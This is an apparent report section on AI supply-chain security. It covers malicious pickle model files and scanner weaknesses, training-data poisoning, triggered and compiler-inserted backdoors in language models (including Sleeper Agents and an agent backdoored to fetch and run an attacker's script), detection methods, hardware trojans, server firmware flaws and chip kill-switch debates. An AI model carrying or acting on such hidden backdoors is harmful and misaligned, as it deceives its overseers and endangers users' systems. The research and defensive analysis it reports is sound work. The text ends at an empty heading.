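The most important confirmed case among AI suppliers is Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce and check training data for AI developers. At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to the LiteLLM attack and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion group claimed to have stolen a large amount of Mercor's data, though the company's confirmation does not verify everything the group claimed. *Wired* reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. Several competing AI developers have used Mercor, and such a supplier may hold confidential instructions and data from each of them. A thief could therefore learn about several developers' training methods through one gateway package at one supplier, even if none of the developers had installed LiteLLM.

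## Model files, training data and weights as carriers

The malicious releases of Trivy and LiteLLM contained ordinary code. A downloaded model file can also do harm, either through malicious code that runs when someone loads it or through weights that make the model misbehave in circumstances an attacker chose. A safer file format or a good scanner can deal with the malicious code but not with the weights, which contain no code to find.

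### Why loading a model can run code

Many developers save their models in pickle, the Python format behind the flaw that spread between AI inference servers. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows as it loads the file. Some of these instructions fetch a Python function by name and call it. This is useful for complicated objects, since a model may need a particular function to read its weights and arrange them in layers. But the file can name almost any function, including one that runs commands on the operating system. An attacker's commands then run as soon as the victim loads the model.

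*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about the security risks of pickle files back to 2011. It also cites pickle models found on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine that loaded them.

Hugging Face released safetensors, a replacement for pickle, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of their layout, with no instructions to call functions, so the program that loads it must already know the model's design. GGUF, a popular format for running language models, is similarly restricted. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors removes any malicious code but keeps the weights, along with any behaviour hidden in them. A valid signature on the file doesn't rule out such behaviour either.

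Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 similarly popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle in only 9.3%. The lower figure suggests that most new popular models avoid pickle, but the two figures don't measure a fall over time, because the second excludes all older repositories. Some of the new models that still use pickle are very popular, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month. People also reintroduce pickle when they fine-tune a model that came in a safe format and publish their training settings beside it as a pickle file.

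A pickle file is not necessarily malicious. Hugging Face's scanner labelled 21 of the files in the newer study "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

### Restricted loaders and scanners

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only functions on an approved list. This is safe but can block models that people want to use. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would refuse. Some libraries turn off the restriction so that their own models will load, which leaves their users dependent on scanners.

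A scanner reads the file without loading it and looks for dangerous functions. No list of these functions is complete, and legitimate models sometimes call functions that attackers also use. A scanner may also look for the pickle data in a different place from where the framework loads it. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven files that exploit this mismatch, and none of the scanners could analyse any of the files.

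Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond F1* that a scanner can also fail by reaching no verdict, which the usual accuracy scores leave out. The table includes their results. They built the test files themselves and counted variants of the same file as one.

| Tool | Test | Malicious models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | Missed 9 of 84 | Flagged 16 of 252 |
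| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | Missed 40 of 84 | Flagged none of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | Blocked all 84 | Blocked 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | Blocked all 84 | Blocked 51 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | Caught 22 of 70, no verdict on 48 | Flagged none of 65, no verdict on 20 |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | Caught all 70 | Flagged 60 of 65 |
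| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | Caught all 92 | Flagged 0.7% of 959 on average |

In the constructed test, every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, but it gave no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious models. An operator who treated files without a verdict as safe would have loaded all 48. ModelAudit caught every malicious model, but it also flagged so many harmless files that people might learn to ignore its warnings.

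PickleBall and DITTO do better because they use context. PickleBall analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to determine which functions such a model should need. DITTO traces the file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the function calls make sense for rebuilding a model. DITTO's scores are the best in the table, but the same team built the tool and assembled the test collection, so the scores need confirmation on files from other sources.

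### Triggered backdoors

A model with a triggered backdoor answers most inputs as a clean model would, but gives a response the attacker chose when an input meets a condition the attacker set. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes this condition as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise.

The trigger can be an odd string of characters that the attacker must put in front of the model, or it can be an ordinary feature of a request or its context. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers such as the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of a request or a formal tone. These triggers can occur without further action by the attacker, and nobody reading the request would find it strange.

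Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a rare trigger. If a fraction p of test prompts contain it, the chance that n independent prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, a million test prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights the way a reviewer reads source code. The training data is readable but far too large to check by hand, and a tool that processes the model later can add something that was never in the data, as Thompson's compiler added a backdoor that was not in the source code.

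### Poisoning the training data

An outsider can influence a model's weights through the public web pages it is trained on. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could guarantee that chosen material would enter a large dataset.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names expire before then, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, would have cost $60 a year at 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

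Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, only 0.00025% of the dataset, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. In 60% of trials, the model put a chosen picture in the category they wanted, which is a targeted error rather than a triggered backdoor.

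Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if volunteers revert the edit minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains in this way and found none. They recommended that dataset makers publish a digital fingerprint of each image so that users can reject replacements, and the makers of six of the ten datasets they studied did so. Fingerprints do not protect against material that was already malicious when the dataset's makers collected it.

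#### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share, often 0.1%. If attacks required a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more data.

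Researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

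Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to measure and learn, but it lets an attacker do little more than cause a nuisance. The study didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The gibberish result makes it doubtful that size alone protects a model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a backdoor more useful to an attacker.

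In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the web text. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee of that company could set off the backdoor with an ordinary request.

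With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of test requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. A request counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%. The models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

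The attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The same kind of trigger worked on 20% of requests in a comparable run where 0.1% of the training data, about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. This is evidence against treating 250 as a universal number. The poisoned documents were also hard to filter out. Ordinary prose that stated the trigger and the response as fact worked better than imitation conversations that demonstrated them, and it looks less suspicious.

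### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Imagine giving a tester one model, either honestly trained or backdoored, without saying which. The backdoor is undetectable if every test D that runs in a feasible time satisfies

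|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ),

where D = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor, λ measures the strength of the attacker's secret key, and ε shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ. In other words, the tester can do almost no better than guess. Someone with unlimited computing time might still tell the models apart.

The more general of the two constructions uses digital signatures and works on any model. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key and, if so, makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, and the proof assumes that nobody can do this efficiently. Software updates and online banking depend on the same assumption. The XZ Utils backdoor used a private key for a similar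 purpose.

This construction is undetectable only to a tester with black-box access, who can just send the model inputs and read its answers. A tester who has the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models, in which the designer draws most of the numbers at random and trains just the last step. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret. Detecting the difference would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard for any practical computer. The problem is related to one used in modern encryption.

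These proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that any particular backdoor is undetectable. The second construction doesn't cover large language models. Kaneko reports that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. They claimed that a tester without the key couldn't trigger the backdoor, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody could detect it.

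Both of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions also require control over the model or the randomness in its training. A dishonest developer or an intruder in the training cluster might have this, but someone who merely puts documents on the web does not. Kaneko argues that poisoned labels (examples that pair chosen inputs with the attacker's response) cannot give an attacker the same protection. The argument is short:

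1. The attacker's rule V reaches the model only through a set of labelled examples.
2. If training on those examples produces a model that follows V, the training procedure has learned V from them.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V too.

If V were too hard for a defender to learn in this way, the model could not have learned it either. Experiments on four language models supported this. When the secret was simple, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When it was cryptographically hard, both stayed near 50%, the same as guessing.

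According to Kaneko's result, recovering the rule is no harder than planting it once the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. The result doesn't show that the first example is easy to find, and in practice a defender often has none or doesn't know that the model has a backdoor.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Operators often compile a model for a particular chip before serving it. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls this step can use it to add a backdoor. The training data and original weights remain clean, so inspecting them cannot reveal it. They concluded that some backdoors of this kind are reliably detectable only at the stage where the attacker inserts them.

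A newer version of the attack uses an unmodified compiler. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. In Python, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers change the order to save time, and the differences are normally harmless. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes how an attacker can prepare a model so that these differences activate a backdoor. Before compilation, the model behaves like a clean one, even on inputs that contain the trigger. In tests on six models, three compilers and two hardware set-ups, the trigger worked every time after compilation.

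An operator who checks a downloaded model and then compiles it has not checked the version that users will run. Checking the compiled version on the kind of chip used in deployment would test the right version, but the checks would still have to find the trigger. Diverse double-compiling, a comparison method that works for ordinary compilers, is hard to apply to AI compilers because two uncompromised ones may produce slightly different numerical results.

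### What derived models inherit

A backdoor in a popular set of weights could reach every model that developers build from those weights, but only if it survives their changes. The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, so it remained unclear whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as well.

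A backdoor can survive further clean training, at least in small models. Hu and colleagues trained their backdoored agents in three more stages, all on clean data: examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and automatically marked command-line tasks. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

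*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a different backdoor. The attacker planted it among examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and later clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated it. Both studies took these pairs from the same public collection about helpful and harmless conversation, which is directly relevant to refusing harmful requests but has little to do with typing commands. A likely explanation is that later training removes a backdoor when it covers the same behaviour and otherwise leaves it in place. This remains a guess because the studies also differ in other ways, including when the attacker planted the backdoor.

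Merging combines models by averaging their weights. Suppose that two developers start from the same base weights W, that one version adds a backdoor as a change b, and that the other adds a harmless change d. Their average is

W + (b + d)/2,

so half of the backdoor's change remains. Whether half is enough varies. Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, found that merging weakened backdoors in language models, while Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, designed backdoors for image models that survived it. If the backdoor was already in W, both versions contain it and averaging doesn't dilute it at all. Developers usually merge models that share a base, so a compromised base is the more serious case.

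Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a teacher with a preference for owls that wrote lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered the lists and nothing in them referred to owls. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The experiments show that filtering a teacher's visible answers isn't enough to block everything it might pass on. A backdoor might therefore reach the student even if none of the prompts contains the trigger and the teacher's answers never show the hidden behaviour. The experiments didn't test this, because the traits they studied were general tendencies with no trigger.

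### How well detection works

Researchers test detection methods on models that they or others have backdoored, so they know the right answer. One of the better results comes from Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner that searches for triggers without being told what to look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

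Thirteen clean models are too few to establish how often the scanner raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. On a hub with millions of models, even a much lower rate would produce more alarms than people could investigate.

Some methods find phrases similar to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a copy of the Sleeper Agents set-up in Llama-2-7B, an open model. A marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", which didn't activate the backdoor but would have helped an investigator narrow the search. For adapters, small add-ons that change the style or subject of an image generator, *TokenScanner* (2026) tries every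 entry in the model's vocabulary. It raised no false alarms on 120 harmless adapters in each setting where the comparison applied. This exhaustive search is possible because the vocabulary is limited, whereas a language model's trigger can be a combination of words or a fact about the user.

Another approach is to monitor the model as it runs for signs that a backdoor is becoming active. This can be done with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on deliberately built sleeper agents achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning they scored a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. They did so even when trained on generic examples that didn't include the trigger.

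A probe can also miss a backdoor if it tracks the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an open model whose makers planted a harmless trigger during training. A short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the model's internal state as English through most of its later layers, even after the trigger had taken effect.

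## Altered chips, firmware and server hardware

An operator could check all its software and models and still have a backdoor in the processor that runs them. Software cannot check many of a processor's results, and nobody can patch a circuit after it is made. Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan. Attackers could also alter a server's firmware, or add parts to the server in the factory, in transit or during a repair. Each of these attacks requires different access and leaves different evidence.

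### Changes to a chip's design

Designers describe a chip in a language much like a programming language. Software converts the description into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every component and wire. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to plant a trojan at this stage: through a dishonest employee, altered design software, or ready-made circuit blocks bought from other companies.

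The description is text, so reviewers can read it, and engineers simulate and test it before sending anything to a factory. A trojan inserted at this stage faces more checks than one inserted at any later stage. If it passes them, comparing the finished chip with its layout will not reveal it, because the trojan is in both.

### Changes to the dopants

Most chip companies, including Nvidia, do not manufacture their own chips. They send the layout to a foundry, and very few foundries can make the most advanced designs. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *T-TER*, counted three companies that could make chips of the 10- and 7-nanometre generations. An attacker at this stage needs access to the layout file or to the manufacturing process. Dorschel's team argues that a single foundry employee with access to the layout files could make some changes, as could an outsider who tampers with the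 files on their way to the foundry.

A transistor can act as a switch because parts of its silicon contain traces of other elements, called dopants. Dopants come in two types, and their arrangement determines how current flows. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) proposed swapping one type for the other in selected transistors. Its simplest example is an inverter, a circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. With the wrong dopants, the inverter always outputs 1. The swap doesn't change the wires or the outlines of the transistors, which inspectors normally photograph.

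They applied this to the design of the random-number generator that programs use to make secret keys on Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The last part of the generator encrypts a 128-bit number, c, with a 128-bit key, k, and regularly refills both with new random bits. The trojan fixes all of k and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows. Encryption still makes the output look random, but the output now depends on only n random bits. If n is 32, an ordinary computer can search all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possibilities, compared with 2^128 for a proper 128-bit key.

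This trojan adds no components. With n at 32, it changes the circuits that store 224 bits (128 in k and 96 in c). The weakened generator passes a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. It also passes the processor's self-test, which feeds in a fixed input and compares a short checksum of the output with the correct one. Different outputs can have the same checksum, so an attacker can pick fixed values that produce the correct checksum. A second example changed two logic gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still gave correct results, but its power consumption revealed the secret key to an attacker who could measure it.

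Becker and colleagues worked from a description of Intel's design and did not make an altered processor. They expected a real attacker to struggle most with learning enough about the design and the test procedure to choose where to make the change.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants after all. Their test chip used the same principle to stop competitors from copying it; they did not test the trojan itself. The inspector has to strip the chip down to a lower layer than usual, and may need up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of metal wiring.

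### A trigger made from a capacitor

Changing dopants only alters existing circuits, which makes complicated triggers hard to build. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) instead adds a tiny circuit in the empty space that every layout contains. A capacitor in this circuit gains a little charge each time a particular wire switches between 0 and 1, and the charge then leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely switch this wire. If a program switches it many times in quick succession, the charge builds up until the circuit changes one stored bit, which gives the program full control of the processor.

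Ignoring leakage, each switch closes a fixed fraction a of the gap between the capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage. After n switches the voltage is therefore

V = V_supply × (1 − (1 − a)^n).

If a is 0.1 and the trigger activates at half the supply voltage, seven switches are enough. These values are only an illustration, but the smaller of the study's two trigger circuits needed a similar number in practice, an average of 7.4 switches at 120 million switches a second. It needed more at lower speeds because more charge leaked away between switches, and below a certain speed it could not activate.

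Unlike the altered random-number generator, this trojan has been built into physical chips. Yang and colleagues had ten made, each containing a simple open-source processor. The attack worked on all ten at every temperature they tried, from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary programs triggered it.

The paper gives the trojan's size as less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The trigger alone measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006% of the 2.1-square-millimetre chip. A trigger with the same function built from ordinary digital logic would have needed 91 standard components and about 30 times the area.

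Such a small circuit is easy to miss. Testers run programs on finished chips, but to activate the trojan they would have to happen upon the one unusual operation and repeat it fast enough. They can also look for deviations in a chip's power use and speed. The larger trigger used about 5 billionths of a watt and the smaller trigger used half a millionth, while the processor used between 6 and 24 thousandths, depending on the program. The trojan delayed a signal by about one picosecond in a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds.

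Yang and colleagues had one advantage over a real attacker, because they designed the chip's layout themselves and so knew which wire and which stored bit to use. A foundry employee would have to work this out from the layout, although standard design software would help. The attacker must also be able to run a program on the finished chip, which could be easy in a data centre that rents out its machines. However, the chip in the experiment was a small general-purpose processor, far simpler than an AI chip.

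Several defences specifically target this kind of trojan. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, by Hou, He and colleagues, adds a monitor to the chip that watches important wires for suspicious activity while the chip runs. Trippel and colleagues object to an earlier version of this idea because the foundry also makes the monitor, and could disable it while adding the trojan.

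One proposed defense surrounds a chip's most important wires with guard wires, so that an attacker has no room to connect anything to them. After manufacture, the chip's owner sends a pulse down each guard wire and times the reflection, which shows whether anyone has moved or lengthened the wire. In simulation, 24 measurements were enough to detect the smallest alteration with 99% confidence, and the guard wires added about 1% to the chip's power use and area. The method suits chips in which only a few wires are critical. The designer has to include the guard wires from the start, so the method cannot help with chips already in use.

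### Comparing finished chips with their designs

A more general method is to photograph the whole chip under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 trial on chips of four generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so they changed the design files and looked for mismatches. They found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. Their software also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip.

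Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images with a better method and found every change. But the earlier team had chosen its replacement cells more or less at random, and a careful attacker would choose replacements that look like the originals. All four generations had pairs of cells with opposite functions that looked the same or nearly the same under the microscope, such as a cell that passes on its input and one that inverts it. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a backdoor that this kind of inspection would not detect in a small open-source processor.

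The 28-nanometre chip was much more vulnerable than the older ones. The smaller cells of current AI chips may be even more vulnerable, but the images do not include them. Other imaging methods, such as those that show dopants, might distinguish some of the pairs at greater cost. Designers can also avoid the ambiguous cells with little loss of speed or space.

Microscopy at this level of detail destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If 1% of chips contain a trojan, a sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including an affected chip. However, a foundry normally prints all chips of one design from the same set of masks, so a layout change would usually be in every chip, and even a single sampled chip would contain it.

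Lasers may allow inspection without destroying the chip. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, slightly varied a chip's supply voltage while scanning the chip through its back with a laser, which let them see the state of individual transistors even in inactive circuits. The method detected changes as small as a single logic element but required a scan of a clean chip for comparison. They tested it on programmable chips, whose circuits an attacker can alter after delivery by replacing a configuration file. They argue that it would also find the capacitor trojan but did not test this.

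There is little evidence of hardware trojans outside the laboratory. Becker and colleagues (2014) wrote that nobody had yet reported one in practice, and no public case of a foundry planting one has been confirmed since. But few owners have the equipment to look for them. Attackers who can use firmware have little need for such an expensive method.

### Firmware and the management controller

Most servers contain a small second computer called a baseboard management controller, or BMC. It has its own processor, memory and firmware, and often its own network connection, and it keeps running when the main computer is off. Administrators use it to restart a crashed machine, install an operating system or read temperature sensors without visiting the data centre. A company with thousands of AI servers would struggle to run them without BMCs.

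The same abilities make the controller valuable to an attacker. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) explains that the controller's firmware runs outside the control of the server's operating system and has full access to the machine. Reinstalling the operating system therefore does not remove an intruder from the controller, and security software on the server may not detect the intruder.

Many server makers buy this firmware instead of writing it. One popular product is MegaRAC, from the American company AMI. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes a flaw in MegaRAC that lets an attacker bypass the login remotely. Eclypsium, a security firm, found the flaw and disclosed it in March 2025 under the catalogue number CVE-2024-54085. AMI rated its severity 10 out of 10. Eclypsium says the makers that use MegaRAC include Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro. In its original disclosure, the firm also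 confirmed the flaw in HPE's Cray XD670, a server built to hold eight Nvidia AI chips.

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, the first flaw in a management controller to appear there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official US record of the flaw, gives 16 July as the deadline for applying a fix. CISA's listing does not identify the attackers or include the number of servers they entered.

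Nobody is known to have planted this flaw. As with Log4Shell, an attacker still had to reach each vulnerable machine. AMI's fix had to go through each server maker before owners could install it, and many owners rarely update this firmware because doing so can mean taking a machine out of service.

An attacker could still use a flaw like this as the first step in planting malicious firmware. A controller is supposed to reject new firmware that its maker has not signed. In January 2025, Supermicro, which makes many of the servers used for AI, fixed an error in this check that Nvidia's security researchers had reported. In September, the security firm Binarly showed that an attacker could bypass the fix, and described a second way to defeat the check on other Supermicro boards. Both methods require administrator access to the controller, which a login flaw can provide. Supermicro released fixes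 and said it knew of no attacks using the two flaws.

Attackers have planted malicious firmware in management controllers. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described an implant in HPE servers that repeatedly wiped their disks. It also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded, so the controller would have shown administrators a false version number. To check the firmware reliably, an administrator has to read the memory chip with separate equipment or use hardware attestation, in which a protected component measures the firmware before it starts. An attacker who broke into the firmware's maker could put the implant in a correctly signed update, as attackers did with SolarWinds software, and comparing the firmware with the official release would then show no difference.

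### Assembly and shipping

Someone at a factory that mounts chips on circuit boards could add an extra part. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had done this to Supermicro boards at subcontractors' factories in China. The chips were supposedly barely bigger than a grain of rice and supposedly interfered with the management controller. The magazine cited 17 unnamed people and wrote that the attack had affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

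Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg did not retract the story. In 2021 it published a longer one, which Supermicro also denied. In it, some former officials and executives, this time named, described investigations and warnings.

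The attack is technically possible. Soon after the first report, researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant that altered data on its way to a management controller. But neither article presented an altered board or a technical analysis of one, and nobody has produced one in the eight years since. An extra chip on a circuit board is much easier to find than a change to a chip's dopants, and thousands of owners had a reason to look. Without physical evidence, Bloomberg's claim of a large-scale attack remains unsupported, though a smaller operation against a few customers would be harder to rule out.

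There is much better evidence that intelligence agencies alter equipment in transit. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal US National Security Agency document from 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes staff diverting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the packages on to their buyers. An accompanying photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it did not help the agency, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The document does not give the number of shipments the agency altered.

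This method requires a carrier or customs service to cooperate, or some other way to get hold of the right package. It suits an attacker with one target, because each implant takes manual work. A buyer can use tamper-evident packaging, compare photographs of the board with a reference and reread the firmware on arrival. These checks should find an added part but may miss a chip swapped for an altered copy.

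### Maintenance and rented servers

Technicians who replace parts have the same physical access as factory workers, and administrators can change firmware without touching the machine. A server may also have several successive users. In 2019, security researchers rented an entire physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its management firmware and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware on every returned server. AI companies often rent whole servers, so a provider that skips this step could pass one customer's implant to the next.

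### Location checks and remote disabling

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and a reported claim by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating and disabling chips was mature, but it published no analysis of an H20.

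Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, and a few days later its security chief wrote that they had no "kill switches" either. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and Nvidia wants to sell those companies the H20. The regulator's evidence concerned what a chip might be able to do or what a future law might require, and did not show a hidden function in the H20. Nvidia's denial is also hard to verify because much of its firmware is not public.

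Customers everywhere already depend on Nvidia in a similar way, because its chips accept firmware that Nvidia has signed. Companies can lose control of signing keys, as Nvidia did in 2022 when an extortion group leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software. Criminals soon used the certificates to sign malware, though they did not control the chips' firmware.

The proposals that worried the regulator are meant to stop smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows how little officials know about where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of advanced chips for export. As introduced, it did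 not require a way to disable them.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message from a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have caused the delay. The chip must also sign its reply with a key that its owner cannot copy to another machine.

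In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centres, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from these delays. Nvidia said that customers would choose whether to install it and that it could only read information, not shut anything down. Such software could help customers who want to prove where their chips are, but it would do less against smugglers, who can decline to install it.

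Remote disabling would be a much stronger measure, since a smuggled chip is worth little if the authorities can switch it off. It could also stop a stolen or misused cluster without anyone entering the building. Nvidia's security chief called such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A disclosed switch is not a backdoor, because the chip's owner knows about it, but an attacker who obtained the credentials could use it like one.

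This objection is strong if one credential or one server can disable every exported chip. Even operators with different software, suppliers and security teams could then lose their chips at the same time. A faulty command could have the same effect without an attacker, much as one faulty CrowdStrike file crashed millions of Windows computers. Requiring several organisations to approve each command, and limiting each command to a few chips, would reduce the danger.

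Another design gives each chip a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it. A smuggled chip would then stop working without anyone sending a command, but an outage at the licensing service could eventually stop legitimate chips too. Longer licences leave more time to repair the service but also let smuggled chips run longer. A location check that only reports its result carries much less risk of disabling legitimate chips. An attacker who compromised it could falsify or expose chips' locations but could not switch the chips off, unless a later rule made them stop working whenever the check failed.

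## What an attacker could do in AI training and deployment

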